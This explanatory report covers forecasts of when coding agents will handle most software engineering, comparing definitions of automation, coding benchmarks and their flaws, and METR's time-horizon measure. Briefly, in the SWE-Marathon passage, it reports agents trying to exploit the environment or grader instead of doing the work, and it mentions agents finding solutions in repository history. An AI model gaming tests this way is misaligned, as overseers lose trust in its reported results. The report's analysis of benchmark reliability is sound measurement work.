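# Forecasting when coding agents will handle most software engineering

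## What coding agents are and which event is being forecast

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software engineering. It reads and edits a project's files, runs commands, and uses the results to choose its next step. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two examples. Several groups have forecast when such agents will handle most software engineering, and their dates differ by years, partly because they disagree about how fast the technology is improving and partly because they are forecasting different events. For example, agents may write most of a company's code long before the company could do without its engineers.

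### Models, harnesses and repositories

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It is trained on a very large body of writing and code. It handles text as tokens, each usually a few characters of code, and its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of how Codex works, notes that this limit covers the model's output as well as its input.

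A model by itself can only produce text. Someone who asks it for a function and pastes the answer into a project is using one-shot output, which is code the model wrote in a single attempt without being able to run and correct it. A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, so that it can test and revise its code. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines an agent as a loop that combines a model with tools, memory and feedback from its environment.

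UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides, separates three layers of software. The model chooses the next step, but nothing on the disk changes until the harness checks that the user's rules allow the step and passes it to the operating system, which carries it out. The slides cite a comparison by the software company LangChain, which kept one model (GPT-5.2-Codex) and changed only the harness. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5. The largest single contribution came from requiring the agent to run its checks. Under the old harness, it had often reread its own code, judged it correct and stopped. A coding agent's benchmark score therefore measures the model and harness together, and either can improve without the other.

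Agents work in a repository, which holds the files of one software project and the history of changes to them. A test suite is a set of small programs that check whether parts of the code produce the expected results. A pull request is a proposed change to a repository, and colleagues review the change before anyone merges it.

### One bug fix, step by step

The UT Austin slides use the example of a small search program that crashes when the user enters an empty search. The engineer starts the agent in the project's directory and types, "Empty searches crash. Make them print no results and return 0." The engineer also tells the agent to keep ordinary searches working and to ask before changing how people call the program.

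The harness combines this request with standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which files and network addresses the agent may use, and the name of the current directory. It sends the whole text to the model. As Bolin explains, the model can respond with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to run something. Here the model first requests a search of the project for the text "empty_query". The harness runs the search, appends the output to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model.

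Suppose the output leads to a file whose code takes the first word of the query without checking that there is one. The model requests an edit that adds the check. It then runs only the tests with "empty" in their names, displays the changes to the file, and runs two programs that check for style faults and mismatched data types. Finally, it runs the full test suite. Suppose two tests fail and fourteen pass, as in the sample result in the slides. The failure messages enter the model's context and might show that the new check also changed the output of ordinary searches that find no match. The model writes a narrower edit and runs the suite again. The loop ends when the model stops calling tools and writes a message to the engineer. The engineer is better off reading the changed lines and the test output than relying on that message.

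Each pass through the loop adds to the text that the model has to process. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls on one request, enough to fill the context window. Codex handles this through compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set number of tokens. The agent loses any detail that the shorter version omits unless it looks that detail up again, so long tasks are harder for reasons that don't arise in a two-minute fix.

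### A ladder of difficulty

Claims about what agents can do become easier to compare when each one has a place on a ladder with six rungs.

The lowest level is compile-clean code, which builds without errors. It needs correct syntax and consistent names and types, but it doesn't have to behave correctly. For example, a search function that never finds anything can still compile.

Code that passes its tests behaves correctly, at least in the cases the tests cover. An agent can also learn from a failing test that something is wrong and often where. This loop of running code and correcting it works best on verifiable tasks, those whose success can be checked quickly and automatically, and programming has many of them.

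To fix a bug in an existing repository, the agent also has to find the fault in code it did not write and repair it without breaking anything else. The empty-search bug is one of the easier tasks at this level.

On a task of many hours, the agent must follow a plan through hundreds of steps and detect its mistakes before later work depends on them. If each step succeeded independently 99% of the time and no error could be repaired, the agent would complete a hundred steps without error only about 37% of the time. Agents do repair errors, so their actual success rate depends heavily on how well they detect them.

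A change across a whole codebase need not take longer than that, but it involves more code. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the coding forecast that accompanied the scenario *AI 2027*, includes a milestone for a project of about a month that alters at most 10,000 lines, in files totalling up to 20,000 lines. The project in the next milestone also takes about a month, but it alters more than 20,000 lines in files totalling over 500,000. At that scale, the agent has to work out which parts of the codebase it needs to read and which files elsewhere depend on the ones it is changing.

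The top level is making a sound design decision, which no automatic check can verify. Two designs may pass the same tests today while one of them makes every later change slower. Choosing between them takes architectural understanding, which means knowing how a system's parts depend on each other, which rules its design follows, and how a change would affect them. In the nearest milestone in Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, the agent works without ready-made tests, from a vague description of what the project should deliver.

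In 2025, forecasters relied on judgement to estimate the size of these upper steps. Lifland estimated that the step to large codebases would take 3 months of AI progress at the 2024 pace, and the step to working without ready-made feedback 6 months. Jurkovic estimated 3 months for each. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated 11 and about 18 months. All of them gave wide ranges, and Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that they had much better data for task length and cost.

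The rungs tend to come in this order, but the kind of work can matter more than its length. In its November 2026 report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that its agents finished 46% of research tasks that take a human two to four hours on their own, and 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. Success varied far more by kind of task, with agents succeeding in 79% of assignments to monitor training runs and 25% of assignments to write code for the systems that serve models to users.

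### Candidate definitions of the event

The simplest definition uses the share of code that agents write. Companies can count this easily, which explains why it is popular in announcements. But it only measures who typed the code, so it can reach 100% however autonomous the agents are. An engineer who dictates every change in plain English, and sends half of them back, can truthfully report that an agent wrote all the code.

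The share of tasks that agents finish unaided comes closer to the ordinary meaning of "handling" work, but it requires a definition of aid. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report that the November one extends, found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If any intervention counts as aid, counting only unaided successes would reduce the total for those tasks by more than half. The share also depends on which tasks agents are given. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

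Measuring the share of tasks that agents handle also requires weighting the tasks. If a firm has 90 one-hour tasks and 10 forty-hour tasks, agents that finish all the short ones and none of the long ones complete 90% of the tasks but 18% of the work hours.

The Automated Coder, a milestone from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, is defined by a comparison rather than by counting. *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes it as an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. The exact test, in a footnote, compares two hypothetical versions of a present-day company. The first has no human coders and may spend 5% of its computing power on agents. The second keeps its human coders but has no AI. The milestone is reached when the first version works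 as fast as the second. The company would then rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

In symbols, let S(H, A) be the speed of the project with human coders H and agents A. The Automated Coder exists once

S(0, A) ≥ S(H, 0).

Neither side of the test includes S(H, A), the speed of the company as it really operates, with human coders and agents working together. Suppose human coders alone reach a speed of 1, agents alone 1.2, and both together 4. These speeds meet the test, yet a company that dismissed its coders would lose 70% of its speed, so no sensible manager would do it. A more demanding test would require that dismissing the coders barely slow the company, with S(0, A) close to S(H, A). People who hear "full automation of coding" may well picture that event instead.

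A survey at OpenAI asked staff a question close to the Automated Coder's: what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer in OpenAI's November report was 40% of their team's headcount. The iXBT news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the number of respondents as 101. Someone who thought the Automated Coder had arrived should be willing to give up every coder on the team, and 40%, though a large share, is well short of the whole team. The comparison is loose, because teams at OpenAI include people who do little coding, the choice was hypothetical, and three months is too short to feel the full effect of losing experienced staff. In a separate poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from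 2024. That poll was about adding a helper for a researcher who stays in place, so it is weak evidence on whether agents could work without the researcher.

*AI 2027* used a stricter milestone, the superhuman coder. Under Lifland and Jurkovic's definition, the company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent completes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 research engineers could run 3,000 agents, which together would do as much coding as 90,000 copies of its best engineer. The tasks include implementing experiments in any researcher's field, but not thinking of the experiments or ranking them. The AI Futures Project later made the Automated Coder its headline milestone, noting that its efficiency requirement is weaker. Forecasts of the two milestones are not interchangeable,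 even when both are labeled "coding automation".

OpenAI has set two goals, which Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) traces to a livestream in October 2025. In it, the chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of an intern-level research assistant and, later, "a legitimate AI researcher". In September 2026 OpenAI declared the research intern achieved by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't set a success rate, limit how often people may step in or require an outside judge, and a handful of successes would satisfy the part about multi-day tasks. The automated AI researcher, still a goal for 2028, is defined even more vaguely, as a system that can work under human supervision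 to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The closest milestone of the AI Futures Project is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes all human researchers obsolete. It must match the top human researcher in research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. OpenAI's definition keeps a human supervisor, so it may describe a much weaker system.

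### The same firm under six definitions

A firm could have agents write nearly all its code while people choose the designs and review the results, and real cases come close. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, told Fortune (2026), "I have not edited a single line by hand since November." He still checks the code, and he did not think engineers could be completely hands-off yet, especially with programs that many people use.

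| Definition | Is the firm automated? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written | Yes | Only who produced the lines |
| Share of tasks finished unaided | Unclear | Whether design and review belong to the task |
| Automated Coder | Unknown | How agents would do after the coding staff left |
| Superhuman coder | No, while review sets the pace | Speed and number of agents |
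| Research intern | Yes, if agents finish research tasks of a few days | Human direction is part of the definition |
| Automated AI researcher | Probably not | How much people may contribute under "supervision" |

Whether most of the firm's tasks count as unaided depends on where a task ends. Most may well count if a task ends when the agent submits a pull request, but none do if it ends when a reviewer accepts the change. The distinction seems to matter, because reports from OpenAI suggest that review is more than a formality. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

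Whether agents qualify as the Automated Coder depends on what work people still do, and hardly at all on the share of code that agents write. A coding staff designs and reviews software, so agents that replace the staff must do both tolerably well, or work fast enough to make up for bad designs by redoing the work. Testing whether they can would require taking the people off some projects and comparing the results, because a firm where people still design and review software every day doesn't show how agents would do without them. People could also disagree about which decisions count as coding. If researchers outside the coding staff choose the designs, those researchers stay in the hypothetical company, and the agents have less work to take over.

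Review also limits speed, which is why the firm falls short of the superhuman coder. If a person needs one hour to check work that would take the best engineer ten hours, that person can approve at most ten engineer-hours of work per hour, however fast the agents write. A thirtyfold speedup for every agent would require much faster review, many more reviewers, or code that people accept without reading.

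OpenAI's research organisation resembles the hard case. Its September report uses a scheme from the research institute Epoch AI to sort AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Use of agents grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. Infobae reports that the researchers in charge of the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with all the core ideas. By GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the division between people's contributions and the agent's had begun to be less clear. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. A definition that relies on people "choosing the designs" will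 become harder to apply as more designs come out of such exchanges between researchers and agents.

A forecast of when agents will handle *most* software engineering could define the event as agents completing more than half of the engineering work at a named group of firms, weighted by the hours skilled people would need for it without AI. Work counts if a reviewer accepts it and no person has edited it or redirected the agent along the way. The total includes hours of design and review, because they are engineering too. Suppose that design, planning and review made up a third of the hours before agents came. The firm in the hard case would then reach two thirds once its agents' changes passed review without correction, and the event would have occurred with every designer still at work. At that point, the Automated Coder might still be years off, or it might already exist unnoticed, since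 no firm has a reason to test whether its agents could replace its engineers.

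## Measuring progress by the share of coding tests passed

A forecast needs a quantity that can still be measured as the technology changes. For coding, the most common choice is the share of tasks a model passes on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks graded in a fixed way. In 2021 a leading model failed most exercises that asked for one short function. By November 2026 the best models passed about two thirds of a set of difficult command-line tasks. No single benchmark covers the whole period, because developers kept replacing tests that had become too easy or proved faulty.

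### HumanEval and pass@k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval and Codex, an OpenAI language model that shares its name with the company's later coding agent. HumanEval has 164 Python exercises. In each one, the model writes a function from a description, and a program runs the function against test cases. The benchmark measures how well a model writes code without being able to run it first.

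The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task passes all its tests. To estimate it, researchers collect n attempts at each task, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) gives the formula for one task, which researchers then average over all tasks:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

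C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k attempts that contain only failures. Subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one success.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task and three are correct. Seven of the ten attempts fail, so the pass@1 score is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from the ten, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the pass@5 score is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Because the same attempts can produce such different scores, scores with different values of k don't belong on one trend line.

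*A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) reports that the largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored 28.8% at pass@1, 46.8% at pass@10 and 72.3% at pass@100. If every exercise had been equally hard, with a 28.8% chance of success on each attempt, the model would have solved about 97% of them within ten attempts. The actual figure was less than half of that because the model solved some exercises nearly every time and others almost never. More attempts help mainly on tasks that a model already solves some of the time.

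Scores at pass@1 rose quickly. The same survey lists 47.0% for code-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, and 69.5% for a version of Meta's Code Llama that the company Phind had trained further. These scores date from 2023 or earlier. Even a perfect score would have shown only that a model could write short, standalone functions.

### From one function to 500 files

In a software project, many files have to work together. Suppose a model writes 500 files in a single attempt and each one compiles with probability 99%, independently of the others. The chance that all of them compile is

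0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066, or about 0.7%.

On average, five files are broken. The model would need a success rate of 99.86% per file for the whole project to have an even chance of compiling.

Assuming independence makes the result somewhat too pessimistic, because real errors cluster. For example, one wrong name in a shared file breaks every file that uses it. If the average stays at 99%, clustering leaves more projects with no errors. But a project that also behaves correctly throughout would be rarer still.

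An agent that can run the code is more likely to produce a project that compiles, because the compiler reports which files are broken and the agent only has to repair those. Suppose each repair works 90% of the time and breaks nothing else. After one round of repairs, the chance that a given file is still broken falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the whole project compiles about 61% of the time. A second round raises this to 95% and a third to 99.5%, even though the model is no better at writing a file on the first attempt.

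The loop removes only errors that some check can detect. If each of the 500 files had a 1% chance of containing an error that no check could detect, the project would be free of such errors only 0.7% of the time, the same as with one-shot output.

### How SWE-bench builds and grades a task

*SWE-bench* (2023) moved testing from single functions to whole repositories. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss code. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers have already resolved, and uses the repository as it was before the fix. The developers' own fix, taken from the pull request that resolved the issue, is the reference solution, or gold patch.

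The task also comes with two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and passes once the issue is correctly fixed. The other passes both before and after a correct fix, and is included to catch damage to features that already worked.

The model receives the text of the issue and the old repository, but not the tests. It writes a change to the code, which the grader applies before running both groups of tests. The model passes only if every test passes. No person reads the code, so a pass doesn't show that the project's maintainers would merge the change.

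In October 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45 of them. *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, a review of the field in 2025, reports that Devin, an early coding agent, raised the record to 13.86% in 2024 and that agents routinely passed 80% in 2025. The review treats these as scores on the same tasks. But the scores of around 80% that OpenAI cites come from SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that leaves out many faulty tasks, so the rise from 13.86% probably overstates the improvement.

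### Why SWE-bench Verified stopped measuring progress

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because some of the original tasks were impossible to pass fairly. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%).

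In 49 of these, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. One task is to make the tool pyreverse read type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function named get_annotation, but that name appears only in the original developers' fix, so a correct solution that uses another name fails before the tests start. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked features outside the description. One of these tasks comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs, but the description covers only one of them. The other seven tasks had various other faults.

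The 59.4% rate was measured only on tasks that o3 found difficult, so it shouldn't be applied to the other 362. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full set. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% could improve by at most 2.7 percentage points.

GPT-5.2 did, however, solve 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires an edit_only parameter that isn't clearly specified in the issue. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. This suggests contamination, where a model's training data includes a benchmark's tasks or their solutions, so the model can reproduce an answer it is supposed to work out. SWE-bench is especially exposed to contamination because its repositories are public and many developers train models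 on public code.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns about each task in the set. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview did this for one task when given only the task's identifier. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have given them away, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. The exercise shows that contamination exists, but not how many points it added to any score.

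OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is now labeled "Flawed" and notes that Epoch significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so a jump in Epoch's scores around then may not come from better models.

### How a model can score 80.3% when 30% of the tasks are broken

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) was designed to be a harder test that resists contamination. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, some of them private tasks, and a task may take a professional hours or days. At its release in September 2025, widely used models scored below 45%. On the 731 public tasks, the best score then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

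OpenAI published an audit of those 731 tasks in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. Agents based on Codex investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher then made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of all 731). In a parallel review, five engineers examined each flagged task and counted 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation it had made five months earlier. Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so there may be more broken tasks.

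The best score, 80.3% (587 passes), is higher than the share of tasks that are sound, which is 72.6% by the first count and 65.9% by the engineers' count. Even if the model passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones by the first count, or 105 by the engineers'.

A broken task can be too easy to pass as well as too hard. Some tasks have low-coverage tests, which check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this fault most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the agent review found it in 4.1%, or about 30. Low-coverage tests can therefore explain many of the surprising passes, but at least 26 remain by the agent review's count and 36 by the engineers'. These tasks must have overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions.

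A model can still pass such a task by guessing the missing detail or inferring it from the surrounding code. It may also remember the original fix, although in February OpenAI had found contamination rarer and milder in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified. Sometimes the answer is in the test environment. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a paper about a scientific AI model, describes a change to the benchmark's official environment that keeps agents from finding the correct solution in the repository's history. It is unclear how many published scores this loophole raised.

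The audit leaves a wide range of possible values for the real success rate. By the engineers' count, if every pass on a low-coverage task was an incomplete fix, the model would have solved about 71% of the benchmark. If instead all its passes were sound and its 144 failures were correct solutions to tasks with unfair tests, it would have solved the whole benchmark. Neither extreme is likely, but the uncertainty is far too large to justify reporting the score to a tenth of a percentage point, as 80.3% does.

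### Terminal-Bench and its changing versions

The developers of Terminal-Bench have dealt with similar problems by revising the test repeatedly. Snorkel AI, a company that supports the benchmark, lists five versions between May 2025 and August 2026 on its page *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. Each task consists of an instruction, an isolated environment, a set of tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The tasks cover software engineering and fields such as data science, security and system administration.

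*Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The fixes, which became version 2.1, raised scores across 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points without any change to the models, though the ranking of the agents stayed nearly the same. Moving an OpenAI model from the Codex harness to Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference harness, lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, which suggests that the agents had run out of time rather than lacked the ability. Differences between published figures are often smaller but still complicate comparisons. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 78.9% in OpenAI's figures and 82.7% on Anthropic's harness.

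A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close to its practical maximum that it no longer separates better models from worse ones. This can happen well below 100%. Vals AI, a company that tests models, closed its *Terminal-Bench 2.0* leaderboard as saturated in June 2026, when the best score was 73.2%. On the corrected version, *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 had 87.6% and GPT-6 Astra had 87.3% on 1 October, and Vals AI has since retired that test too. SvelteBench, a small personal project that tests code for the web framework Svelte, is an extreme case, with 31 models tied for first place at 100%. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 93.3% on it, behind the much older Claude Opus 4.6, which is unlikely to reflect a real decline in coding ability.

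Version 3.0, released in July 2026, has a new and harder set of tasks. Terminal-Bench published scores for six models on both the old and new versions:

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

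The new tasks also separated the models more clearly. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points to 12.7.

Version 4.0 followed in August. According to Terminal-Bench, its developers removed eight tasks, including two that every latest-generation model had solved in all five attempts. They also corrected other tasks and set an eight-hour time limit for every task. Fable 5 scored 44.5% on this version in Snorkel AI's table, almost 11 points above its score on version 3.0, though different run settings may explain part of the change.

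The newest results, as of late November 2026, come from Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, leads with 67.2%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Snorkel AI reports margins of error of about three points for the leading models in its own runs, so the order of these three is uncertain.

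Other developers have made tests with much longer tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks, and each attempt uses an average of 27.2 million tokens. In June the leading agents solved fewer than 30%. In 13.8% of attempts, agents tried to exploit the environment or the grader instead of doing the work, so developers of long tasks have to guard against false passes.

### What a forecaster can infer from a score

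A rising score is good evidence of progress when the tasks, harness and budget stay the same. In Snorkel AI's table for Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, scores 23.6%, and Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, scores 64.8%. Both ran in Claude Code at the highest effort setting. The difference is more than ten times the margin of error on either score, so the newer model can clearly do more tasks of this kind.

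The level of a score is much harder to interpret. In October 2026, Opus 5.5 had scores of 87.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 64.8% on version 4.0. Snorkel AI also listed it at 39.3% on Senior SWE-bench, which tests senior-level engineering tasks, and at 16.6% on SWE-bench CLI, which tests code changes across several files. Someone who saw only one of these results might think the model could do almost all software engineering or very little of it. None of them measures the share of engineering work the model can do, because the tasks were not chosen in proportion to the hours engineers spend on them.

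Drawing a straight line through the scores adds another problem, since they can't exceed 100%. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months, or about seven points a month. At that rate, a straight line reaches 100% in under three months and then continues to 107% and 114%. On SWE-bench Verified, a gain of six points in six months puts 100% another 19 months away. Both benchmarks test models on changing code in existing repositories, yet measured progress is seven times as fast on SWE-bench Pro.

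Scores on a fixed test usually follow an S-shaped curve. They rise slowly while almost every task is too hard, quickly once many tasks become solvable, and slowly again when only the hardest or faulty ones remain. Extending a straight line from the steep part overestimates later scores, and the flat part at the top can make it look as if the models have stopped improving.

Forecasters can partly correct for this by tracking the odds of passing, p/(1 − p), where p is the share of tasks passed. The odds grow without limit as p approaches 100%. But the calculation depends on how many tasks are solvable. When the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, the odds rose from 3.0 to 4.2, a factor of 1.4. If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, the odds on the other 418 rose from 8.6 to 30, a factor of 3.5. Progress over those six months could therefore look slow or fast, and before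 the audit a forecaster had no good way to tell which was right.

Predictions of SWE-bench scores are easy to check, which makes them useful for judging forecasters. They don't give a date for automated engineering, because a model that passes every task may fail on slightly harder work. A new benchmark leaves room for scores to rise again, but its builders often choose tasks that current models fail, so a low starting score partly reflects that choice. Comparing models across successive benchmarks requires a common measure of task difficulty, such as how long each task takes a skilled person.

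## Measuring progress by the length of task an agent can finish

A two-minute fix and a week-long project can be compared by how long each takes a skilled person. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, built the best-known measure of AI progress on this idea, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

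The figure describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent takes to finish it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR gets most of its money from private philanthropies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits in exchange for help testing their models.

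### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first collects self-contained tasks that a program can score. The original suite combined two collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, with 66 new and much shorter tasks. The tasks take people between a few seconds and about eight hours, and most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. One of the longest is to speed up a Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics chip. Each task has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task, because many people could share them. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes the next fault.

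METR then pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If three engineers take one, one and eight hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is three hours and 20 minutes. For tasks without a reliable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took to do the task while checking it for faults.

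Next, METR chooses a harness for the agent, adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set, within limits on tokens and time. Software and human reviewers look for runs that broke the rules. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. METR then fits a curve to the passes and failures and finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80% success.

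### The curve and what it implies

Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the time that experts needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed, and the models of early 2025 passed almost all of the very short tasks. METR describes the relation with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 100%:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h50 − log2 t)))

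Here t is the human time for the task, h50 is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. h50 and β are fitted to match the results as closely as possible. When t equals h50, the two logarithms cancel and the probability of success is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two has the same effect on the odds of success as going from four hours to eight. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) relates the method to item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. METR's version uses human time to represent difficulty.

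On the original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings, so

β = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.4.

At that slope, doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. On the curve, Opus 4.5 has a 71% chance of finishing a one-hour task and a 43% chance of finishing an eight-hour task.

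The formula also gives a horizon for any other success rate. At 95% the odds are 19 to 1, which puts the horizon 7.3 doublings below 289 minutes, at about 2 minutes. That figure is an extrapolation, because the fit depends most on tasks that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and those results are weak evidence of how rarely it fails easy tasks.

Another curve can have the same 50% horizon as METR's but a very different 95% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a model in which an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The table compares the two curves for a 50% horizon of 289 minutes.

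| Success rate | METR's curve | Constant risk of failure |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20% | 52 hours | 11 hours |
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 minutes |

The 2-minute figure is also doubtful for a more specific reason. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* re-analyses METR's data and finds that the time a task takes humans is a good guide overall to how hard it is for AI, but that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. METR's curve for Opus 4.5 falls from 95% success to about 80% over almost the same range. If tasks barely get harder there, the true success rate should fall less than the curve shows, and a small change in results could move the 80% horizon by many minutes.

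METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could determine the result. For example, if one task in a group of 20 short tasks is unfair, even a perfect model would score only 95%. METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%, but knowing how fast the 99% horizon grows isn't enough to work out how long it is.

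### Half of the tasks or half of the attempts

A 50% success rate could mean that the agent always solves half the tasks, or that it solves every task half the time. METR's results for GPT-5, whose horizon on the original suite was a little over two hours, lie between the two. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

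The distinction affects how useful the agent is because, as with pass@k, more attempts at a task help only if the results vary. Even then, someone has to identify the wrong attempts unless the company has an easy and reliable way to check them.

The length of task an agent can finish at a 50% success rate can also grow faster than the length it can finish at 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Opus 4.5 more than doubled the 50% figure but raised the 80% figure by only two minutes, because it had improved mainly on long tasks that it still often failed. The 80% figures alone would have shown almost no progress between August and November 2025.

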